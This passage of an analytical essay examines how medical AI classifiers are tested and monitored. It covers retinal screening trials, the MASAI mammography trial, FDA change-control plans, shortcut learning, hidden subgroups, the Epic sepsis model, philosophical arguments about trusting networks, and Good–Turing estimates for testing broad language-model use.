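The evidence came largely from a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues ran at ten American primary-care practices in 2017 and reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. Staff at the practices, who had never photographed an eye, took the pictures after four hours of training.

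The reference standard was much more demanding than the test. Specialist photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, as well as scans that measure the thickness of the retina. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures by majority vote without seeing the tool's output. IDx, which developed the system, paid for the trial, so a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it and the results until the data were final.

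| | Result | 95% interval | Target | Value the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The investigators set the values in the last two columns in advance. Both estimates exceeded their targets, but the investigators tested only whether the true values were above 75% and 77.5%. The interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity reached that target.

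These figures leave out 81 of the 900 participants. Eight did not complete the procedures, and 40 had no complete grade from the reading centre. If the reading centre had contradicted the tool on all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The tool could not get a usable picture from the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. A practice that refers everyone without a result would still catch those ten. If it sent them home instead, it would catch 173 of 208 patients with the disease, or 83%.

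The trial also needed enough diseased patients to measure sensitivity, so partway through, the investigators began to recruit people with high blood sugar. These recruits made up 101 of the 198 diseased patients in the analysis. The investigators corrected specificity for this change but not sensitivity. If these patients had more advanced disease than usual, the tool may miss somewhat more cases in an ordinary practice than it did in the trial.

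An almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the ten-point drop to 87% in the trial. In the laboratory study, experts judged the same pictures as the tool, while the trial's Wisconsin readers judged pictures covering more than twice the area. In the clinic, novices took the tool's photographs, and specialist photographers took those for the reference standard. The trial also enrolled patients as they came, which left less chance to select clear cases. A larger laboratory test would have made the 97% estimate more precise but no closer to the trial result.

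The system's sensitivity was 87%, while earlier studies that judged ophthalmologists by the same grading scale put theirs at 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies used other patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the system was at least as good at finding disease as many of the specialists who would otherwise do the screening. It also detected all 16 patients with proliferative disease.

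### Retinal screening in routine use

A trial protocol can make a tool look more usable than it will be in a busy clinic. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Only 63% got a result, because staff could not take a full set of pictures for 10.5% of patients and the system rejected the pictures of another 26%. In the American trial, the system gave a result for 96% of patients with a reference grade.

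Differences in procedure probably explain most of the gap. The German team did not dilate pupils, because a screening site may have no eye doctor to deal with complications. They also did not retake rejected pictures, because a busy clinic may lack the time. In the American trial, operators could do both, and only about 65% of participants were finished after the first set of photographs.

Whether a patient got a result also depended on who took the pictures. One nurse failed to obtain pictures from 16% of her patients and another from 3%. A medical student had 47% of pictures rejected on the first day and none on the fourth, but 19% after a break of more than six months. Patients without a result were also older and had smaller pupils. Readers could have learned little about these patients from an accuracy figure based only on patients with results.

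A public clinic in the Indian town of Moga had the opposite problem with a different tool. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that the tool gave a result for 682 of 686 eyes, including nearly all of the 50 that human graders considered ungradable. Its sensitivity was 79% for retinopathy that needed referral, but 26.5%, or about nine of 34 eyes, for swelling at the centre of the retina. A single accuracy figure would have hidden that weakness, because few eyes had the swelling.

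Randomised trials can also show whether patients are better off. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports ACCESS, a trial in young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an AI examination during a diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had their eyes examined. If only a fifth of patients attend an examination, even a perfect one would find at most about a fifth of the disease. A tool that misses one case in eight could therefore find far more disease because more patients are tested. Accuracy studies cannot show this effect, since everyone in them has the test.

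Evidence collected after release is still scarce. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found none for most of the retinal products it lists. American clinics have made little use of these tools. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million patients in which the billing code for AI retinal screening appeared only 3,440 times from 2019 to 2023.

### MASAI: radiologists working with a classifier

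The MASAI trial in Sweden instead tested a classifier that shares the work with doctors. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. In the trial's AI group, a score from the software determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the software also helped them detect cancers. The software was Transpara version 1.7.0, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026).

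Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and excluded only 19 from the analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers are a good independent standard because doctors diagnose them regardless of what the software or the radiologists concluded.

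| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (95% interval 1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two interval-cancer rates had to stay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its criterion. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the result does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

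The main comparison rests on only about 175 interval cancers, even though each group had about 53,000 women. At 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without, there were roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. By the usual approximation, two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the upper confidence limit past 1.20.

The difference in sensitivity is clearer statistically (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. This agrees with ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), which reports that an earlier analysis of the trial found 29% more cancers with AI support. So AI support led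 to nearly 80 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two-year period, and screening is meant to find those early. Others might never have harmed the woman. The trial's follow-up is too short to distinguish the two. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types, which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report those counts descriptively, without a formal test.

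All these results measure radiologists and software working together. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so MASAI does not show the classifier's sensitivity on its own or support letting it clear mammograms that nobody reads. It also does not separate the effect of choosing one or two readers from the effect of helping them to find cancers. It does support a limited delegation, which is dropping the second reading for women with low scores. ICT Health reports a 44% reduction in screen reading. Countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram would not get this saving, because they have no second reading to drop.

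A trial like this can reveal errors in how people use a tool, such as radiologists relying on it too much. But nearly five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the main result, and a hospital that buys the software now may be offered a later version than the one in the trial.

### Monitoring when the right answer is late or missing

A clinic that uses a retinal classifier soon learns about its false alarms, because specialists examine the patients it flags. The clinic learns much less about the cases the classifier misses, because the patients it clears go home without that examination. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that developers who remove the clinician from each decision also lose a continual source of feedback. Breast-screening programmes learn of many missed cancers, but up to two years later.

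One remedy is to label a random sample of past cases. For ARDA, reviewers drew about 400 images each quarter, and three American ophthalmologists graded each one. The published audit covers 4,537 patients from 45 Indian sites between 2019 and 2023. The tool referred all 146 patients with advanced disease to a specialist, including four it had graded as having only moderate disease, because moderate disease also leads to a referral.

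Brant and colleagues report this as a miss rate of 0%. With no misses among 146 patients, the upper bound is about 2% by the rule of three. Brant and colleagues also estimate that at least 22,200 patients with advanced disease have been referred since 2019. If the true miss rate were at the upper bound, the tool would have missed about 450 more.

The audit has other limits. Most of its authors worked for Google or its partners. They excluded images on which the three graders could not agree, and the tool may well be wrong most often on those images. The graders worked from the same photographs as the tool, as in the IDx-DR laboratory study, so they could not see disease outside the picture. Still, the audit is much better evidence than most products have.

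A quarterly sample is also better at detecting some changes than others. Four hundred images include only about 15 with advanced disease. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 90%, the expected number of misses in a quarter would rise from about 0.5 to 1.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A large fall in specificity would show up quickly in the other 385 images. A clinic worried about misses can check extra images from patients whose scores were just below the threshold, provided it weights the results to correct for oversampling these patients.

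Between audits, a clinic can track signals that don't require knowing the correct diagnosis, such as the share of patients the tool flags, the share of images it rejects, and the patients' ages. A clinic that screens 500 patients a week with the tool in the first table would expect about 35 flags. Chance alone would rarely push the number below 18 or above 53, so the clinic could set an alarm for any week outside that range.

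If specificity fell to 90%, the tool would flag about 66 patients a week, and the alarm would sound. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the tool would miss three in ten patients with advanced disease but still flag about 30 patients a week, so the alarm would not sound. Such an alarm is nearly useless for detecting missed disease when the disease is rare, but it would have caught the Toronto kidney model on its first day, because that model flagged everyone. The alarm can also sound for harmless reasons, such as a clinic starting to see sicker patients, so it is sensible to label a fresh sample before concluding that the tool is at fault.

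It is unclear how often hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations for monitoring but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### What the FDA requires

The FDA has not settled how manufacturers should measure performance after release. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The agency asked manufacturers and hospitals which measures they use, what prompts a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

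The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life covers monitoring after release. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the FDA still planned to issue a final version, which is on the "B-list" of the agency's planned guidance documents.

The rules on planned changes are more developed. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it expects to make and how the changed device must perform. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The final guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a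 new submission. The Congressional Research Service notes in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that the guidance's recommendations are not binding, and that the device must remain safe and effective after the change.

Such a plan is less strict than Littlewood's rule of treating every repaired program as new. But the manufacturer must commit to a test before it knows how the new version will perform, so it cannot choose a flattering one afterwards. The assurance this gives depends on how demanding the agreed test is.

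A large change may still require a full trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor to IDx-DR that uses a cheaper handheld camera, takes one picture of each eye instead of two, and covers less of the retina. The system's developers tested it on new patients at eight primary-care practices in 2023.

### Why the method works for narrow classifiers

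Testers of these tools could keep the software unchanged while they gathered cases. IDx-DR did not change during its trial, and the MASAI investigators used one numbered version. All the cases in each trial were therefore evidence about a single system, whereas Waymo's miles were driven by more than one version of its software.

Screening programmes also keep taking the same kinds of pictures of the same kinds of people, so last quarter's patients are a fair guide to next quarter's until a camera, a procedure or the population changes. When one does change, as with undilated pupils in Germany, staff can often see the effect in the number of rejected pictures.

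Testers could get the right answer from a source other than the tool. The Wisconsin readers worked from better photographs than IDx-DR did, and the interval cancers in MASAI were found without the software. Such standards are expensive, but they do not depend on whether an output sounds convincing.

Finally, with only two outputs, every result falls into one of the four inner cells of the first table, and a clinic can decide in advance how serious each error is. Adding even a few outputs makes this harder. In Germany, IDx-DR graded retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Among patients with usable pictures, its sensitivity for severe disease was 94%, but its grade matched the examining doctor's exactly in only 54% of cases. Hunfeld and colleagues note that specialists also disagree about the boundary between mild and moderate disease, so some of the mismatches may be the doctors'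 errors.

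## Why a passed test may not carry over to the next hospital

A hospital that buys a classifier usually has to rely on tests done elsewhere, and its own patients, scanners and staff will differ from those in the tests. Statisticians call this a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the cases tested and the cases seen in use. Many shifts are harmless, but a shift makes the classifier less accurate when it removes something the classifier relied on, and the test score doesn't show what that was.

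### Shortcuts

A network in training can use any feature that correlates with the labels, even one unrelated to the disease. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but not in other settings. Grote and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

A classifier can learn to rely on which hospital an image came from, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They trained a network to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested it on held-out X-rays from both places and on X-rays from Indiana, which they had not used in training. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2%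 of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone, which would be odd if it detected only pneumonia. The hospitals' different pneumonia rates explain this. In the combined test, about 91.5% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without it came from NIH. The AUROC compares a random image with pneumonia to a random image without it, and there is a 73% chance (0.915 × 0.80) that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A model can rank that pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so a guess is right half the time. A model that used only the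 hospital would therefore score about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues built such a model, which ranked images by the pneumonia rate of the hospital they came from, and it scored 0.861.

Networks are very good at recognising which hospital an image came from. A second network, trained only for this task, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

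To check that the disease rates were to blame, the researchers put together training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
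| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more recognising the hospital could help a network, the better it did on held-out images from the same hospitals and the worse it did on images from Indiana. Someone who chose among these three networks by the usual test on held-out images would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility, so part of the difference in rates came from labelling. Shortcuts are a risk when a classifier moves to a new hospital, but in two of the study's five comparisons between home and outside hospitals, the score did not fall significantly.

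A shortcut can also arise inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% of images against 33%). A network could tell the two departments apart without error. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only when they checked the images by hand.

Developers can sometimes remove a shortcut once they know about it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier whose training penalised any dependence on the view position, the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest. The developers had to suspect this shortcut before they could penalise it. The classifier did better than a standard network on images from outside hospitals.

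### Subgroups hidden by the average

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can be fatal if untreated. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes saw that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain.

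He then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a visible drain and found one in 80% of them. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Doctors had already found and treated the patients with drains, so the network did worse on the group that needed it more.

As with the two eye clinics, the average depends on the mix of patients. In an emergency department, where few patients have drains yet, the network would probably do worse than its overall score.

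An average can hide a weak subgroup even when the network isn't relying on a shortcut like the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays and has an AUROC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 with a pattern they call cervical, which runs through the neck of the thigh bone. About seven of the roughly twelve missed fractures were therefore cervical, though these made up only 13% of the total. Cervical fractures were uncommon in the data, so the network had fewer examples to learn from and the misses hardly changed the average.

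Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of choosing slices, the subgroups that testers assess separately. Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label the test images accordingly, but this is slow and leaves out any subtype they did not think of. A specialist can look through the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may miss one, especially if it is rare. A program can also group images that the network processes in similar ways and compare the groups' error rates. This grouping worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where 84% of the pneumothoraces in the low-error group had drains, against 17% in the high-error group. It did not separate the known subtypes in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

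Even when a hospital knows which slice of patients to worry about, it may have too few cases to tell how well the tool works for them. The hip network, for example, found about 90% of 38 subtle fractures, but the 95% interval runs from about 75% to 97%.

### Networks with equal scores that behave differently

Training starts from random settings, so two runs on the same images produce different networks. These networks can have the same test score while depending on different features. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test do not determine which of many equally high-scoring networks the developers will get.

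Suppose every image of a pneumothorax in an archive also showed a chest drain. One network might respond to the drain and another to the edge of the collapsed lung. Both would get the same score on held-out images from that archive, however many there were, because the two features always occur together. In an emergency department, where nobody has inserted a drain yet, the first network would miss nearly every pneumothorax, while the second might do well.

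D'Amour and colleagues trained several retinal classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers scored similarly on images from familiar types of camera, but their scores varied more on a type that was missing from the training images. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, adds that developers find it hard to discard the bad networks from such a set, because they cannot tell by inspecting a network which features it depends on.

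If the agreed test in an FDA change control plan uses only familiar kinds of image, a retrained version can therefore match the old one's score and still do worse on images from a hospital's unusual camera. Developers can look for this problem by training several networks and comparing them on unfamiliar images. A hospital that buys one finished product can't make that comparison, so it has to test the product on its own images.

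### A setting that changes the inputs

A tool can also fail even when its network works just as it did in the laboratory. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients, according to Datamation's *What We Learned from Google's Healthcare AI Mixed Results*, so a classifier that could screen for diabetic eye disease was attractive. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist's reading, while Google's tool could give a result in ten minutes and had been about 90% accurate in the laboratory.

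Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched the tool in use at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The tool was designed to reject poor-quality photographs to guard against wrong results. But busy nurses often had to take pictures in rooms that were not dark enough, and Datamation reports that the tool rejected about a fifth of the images. Slow internet connections delayed the uploads, and screening fell to about five patients an hour. Some patients waited days for a diagnosis.

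None of this would appear in an accuracy figure for the images the tool accepted. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a news report on the Thai study, noted that approval rules in the United States and Europe focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require a tool to improve patient outcomes.

Google's partners later ran a larger study at nine primary-care sites in the Thai national screening programme. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the tool had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95% for sight-threatening disease, and patients received their results at once. The study excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph, so it is weaker evidence on the problem the nurses had met. The 2026 German study of IDx-DR showed that this problem persists.

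### Two outside validations from 2021

The studies so far show how a classifier can fail, and two American studies from 2021 show how much performance commercial products can lose when people other than the developers choose the test cases.

Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*, tested seven systems from five companies on the same 311,604 retinal photographs, without excluding poor-quality images. The photographs came from 23,724 veterans seen at government health services in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the original graders' decisions about whom to refer. One system missed about a quarter of the cases of proliferative retinopathy.

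Since every system was tested on the same patients and photographs, the spread comes from the systems. A clinic could not have assumed that all "retinopathy AI" was equally accurate. The original graders made mistakes too, so Lee and colleagues had experts regrade a subset. Against the experts' grades, most of the systems still did no better than the original graders, though two had higher sensitivity.

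The other study concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that calculated a sepsis risk score from a patient's record, and hundreds of hospitals had it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed during 2,552 of them.

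| | Result in Michigan |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.63 (Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83) |
| Stays that triggered an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases without an alert | 1,709 (67%) |
| Share of alerts that were right | 12% |

These figures count only scores from before sepsis began, when a warning is useful. When Wong and colleagues also included scores from the three hours after onset, the AUROC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported. By then, staff had often started tests and treatment, and their orders were in the record. So at least part of the gap probably came from how people scored the model, and a hospital could have missed it even when testing the model on its own patients.

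The products tested in both studies are now out of date. The health news site STAT reported in 2022, in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, that Epic was changing the model's inputs, its definition of onset and its advice on adapting the model to local patients. For retinopathy, ARDA had far higher sensitivity in the Indian audit than any system in the veterans' study, though the audit measured it for a narrower target and only on photographs clear enough to grade. The best tools have improved, but the German results show that a hospital still can't assume a published figure will hold there.

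A hospital can use a fairly small number of its own X-rays to check whether a model's test results carry over. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, in *The Challenge Dataset*, a 2022 preprint, tested a commercial chest X-ray model at a hospital group near Toronto. On the 250 most recent X-rays, a small operational test, the model's sensitivity was 75.2%, compared with the 95.9% its developer had reported, and its specificity was 82.9% instead of 93.4%. Even the top of the 95% interval for sensitivity, 82.4%, is well below the developer's figure. They also assembled 160 harder images, a form of debug testing, and the model detected only about half of the 40 with critical findings. The 410 images equal about 1% of the X-rays the group takes in a year.

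### Whether a track record is enough

Philosophers disagree about what such failures mean for trust. Duede argues that past accuracy alone cannot justify believing that a deep network is reliable. A test score supports a prediction only if future cases resemble the test cases. Because of underspecification, the network may depend on features that do not predict well elsewhere. There may also be so many kinds of rare events that even a large test leaves out most of them. Scientists cannot inspect a network to find out where it will fail, because networks are opaque.

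Random sampling gives an upper bound on the error rate that holds however varied the inputs are, and the bound covers every rare kind of case in proportion to how often it occurs. The argument from rare events is therefore weaker than it looks. Underspecification doesn't weaken the bound, because the bound applies to the particular network that was tested. Duede's argument has more force when the new cases come from a different place or time than the test cases. Rare events also matter more if the claim is about harm, because an error on one unusual case can do more damage than errors on a thousand ordinary ones.

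People have long trusted instruments they could not explain. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time had an adequate theory of lenses. Duede accepts such trust because a fixed physical process links an instrument to what it measures, so users who have learned its limits can rely on it within them. No physical law links a network's output to a patient's disease in the same way. Scientists can check the principles built into a computer simulation and ask a human expert for reasons, but they can do neither with a network.

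Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, and that the justification will come partly from new ways of experimenting on them. Grote and colleagues object that he does not explain what this would involve, beyond better tools for interpretation.

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that a plausible estimate of reliability requires some interpretability as well as statistics. Statistical errors follow a known distribution, so testers can calculate their size. Testers can estimate systematic errors, such as those from an unrepresentative sample or a wrong model, only by making further assumptions. No amount of data removes the need for these assumptions, because infinitely many models fit the same data but make different predictions about the next case. All science depends on such assumptions, but Scorzato argues that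 the complexity of deep networks makes theirs unusually hard to judge.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood. Doctors relied on evidence that the drugs worked, and London thinks careful testing can justify using a classifier in the same way.

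*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed a more general version of this view, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. As Grote and colleagues describe it, we are justified in trusting a model's outputs if a reliable process produces them. A single good score is not enough to show that the process is reliable. The evidence includes formal checks, benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, the record of earlier uses, and expert judgement. Grote and colleagues doubt that even this evidence is enough in medicine or criminal justice, because experts there disagree about how far to rely on such models.

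Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, treats trust as a contract that states what a model should do and on which cases. If users can draw many cases from the setting the contract covers, they can measure whether the model meets its terms without knowing how the model works. Shen argues that being able to run the model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. He concedes that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed and can help when the contract is vague. His argument assumes that a model behaves the same way wherever it runs, which suits a retinal classifier better than generative models that behave differently when tested.

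### Which failures in-situ testing would have caught

The two sides can be compared on the failures described above.

| Failure | Would a random sample of local cases have shown it? | What testers needed to know to foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia network in Indiana | Yes, given enough diseased patients | Disease rates differed between the training hospitals, and the images showed where they came from |
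| Scanner shortcut inside one hospital | No, as long as the same scanners serve the same departments | Which department used which scanner |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | Only if testers scored those patients separately | A drain means that doctors have already treated the patient |
| Networks with equal scores | Yes, for the network that the hospital bought | Which features each network depended on |
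| Rejected photographs in Thailand | Yes, within days | How nurses took the pictures |
| Retinopathy systems on veterans' images | Yes | Unclear, since the study did not trace the causes |
| Epic's sepsis alerts | Yes, if testers counted only early warnings | When staff began to suspect sepsis |

For most rows, more testing in real use would have revealed the failure, which supports Shen and London. Discovering that a tool rejected a fifth of its photographs, or that two thirds of sepsis cases triggered no alert, didn't require a theory of neural networks. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool works there now should run it on a sample of its own patients.

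The scanner shortcut is the best example in support of Duede and Scorzato's argument. A network that had learned it could pass a fair test on Mount Sinai's own patients, and its accuracy there would be real. If the hospital then moved the scanners between departments, the accuracy could fall suddenly. Monitoring might detect the fall later, but only someone who knew about the shortcut could have predicted it. The comparison with medicines fails here because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital and keeps working when the hospital replaces its equipment.

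But most of the knowledge that would have helped was about hospitals. Heat maps of the network's responses did help Zech and colleagues spot the metal tokens. However, people discovered the scanner problem by looking at the images, and a radiologist who knew what a drain was for discovered the drain problem by looking at the errors. Of the cases in the table, only the networks with equal scores required knowledge of what had happened inside a network. So Scorzato is right that statistics must be supported by some understanding of what causes errors, but on this evidence much of that understanding can come from clinicians and technicians who know how the images and labels were produced.

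Knowing how a network can fail also helps people design tests. When Sanayei and colleagues chose their hard images, they included 20 pneumothoraces with chest tubes and 20 without, because earlier research had shown that networks could mistake the treatment for the disease. A random sample of 250 X-rays might have contained too few untreated cases to show a difference. But someone has to discover a weakness before anyone can design a test for it, so a test will cover undiscovered weaknesses only by chance.

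## Why coverage falls as the range of outputs widens

The number of test cases needed for a zero-failure bound does not depend on how many inputs are possible. Opinion polls rely on the same fact, since a random sample of 1,000 voters gives about as precise an estimate for a country as for a city. So it is puzzling that wide tasks are harder to test than narrow ones.

The bound needs independent cases drawn at random from future use, and an oracle that judges them correctly. A wider task makes these conditions harder to meet, and it also makes a bound on the average less useful. Many engineers would instead blame the size of the input space. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a view from work on critical systems that testing can't give strong assurance about learned systems because it reaches only a fraction of the possible examples in any feasible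 time. But this is just as true of the retinal tool, whose testers see almost none of the possible photographs, and it doesn't invalidate the bound.

Zhao compares five things whose failure probability someone might want to estimate, and shows how the conditions get harder across them. The table gives part of the comparison.

| | One trial | What the tester must know about use | What can link one trial to another |
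|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | One toss | Only how the coin is tossed | An unstable tossing mechanism |
| Safety software | One demand to act | How often each kind of demand arises at the plant | Incomplete resets between demands |
| Image classifier | One prediction | The mix of images in use | Duplicates, or images from the same source |
| Driverless car | One trip, or a distance | How likely each route, traffic pattern and kind of weather is | Neighbouring miles share a road and its weather |
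| Language-model service | One task, perhaps over several turns | Users, aims, languages, histories and retrieved documents | Earlier turns, memory, shared users and documents |

The same arithmetic can apply in every row, but someone testing a coin has almost nothing to find out before using it. Zhao adds that a language model is not always the hardest case. The difficulty comes from the width of the task rather than the kind of model. A clinic that uses a language model only to sort incoming mail into three folders can test it much as it would test a classifier.

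### A profile that nobody can list

Suppose a hospital lets its staff use a language model for any writing task. To learn what the task mix is, it logs 10,000 requests, sorts them into types and finds 1,200 types that appear exactly once. (The hospital and its figures are invented.) The Good–Turing estimate uses that count to work out how much of future use will consist of types that are missing from the log:

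share of use in unseen types ≈ types seen once ÷ sample size = 1,200/10,000 = 12%

This works because each request in the log can be treated as if it had arrived after the other 9,999. For 1,200 of the requests, none of the others is of the same type. The next request to arrive is in nearly the same position, so it has about a 12% chance of being of a new type. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and Böhme (2018) applied it to software testing in *STADS*.

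The estimate is fairly precise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz: with probability at least 1 − *γ*, the error is no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*)

where *N* is the sample size. For 10,000 requests and 95% confidence this comes to about 5 percentage points, so the true share lies between 7% and 17%, whatever the types are and however common each one is. The typical error is much smaller. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/*N*, which means a typical error of less than one point here.

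A gap of 12% is consistent with the rule of three. If the hospital checked all 10,000 outputs and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 0.03%. That bound includes the unseen types because a random sample contains rare types in proportion to their combined share, even though it misses most of them individually. If 12% of use is in unseen types and the overall failure probability is at most 0.03%, those types can fail in no more than 0.25% of cases on average.

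That reassurance holds only while the mix of requests stays the same. A type that makes up 0.02% of requests could fail every time without pushing the overall failure rate above the bound, and it would have a 14% chance of never appearing in the log. If a new reporting rule then raised its share to 5%, the overall failure rate would rise from about 0.02% to about 5%. If the type had never appeared in the log, the hospital could not predict this rise by reweighting its results, because it would have none for that type. The retinal clinic's mix changes too, but mostly among a few kinds of photograph that it has already tested.

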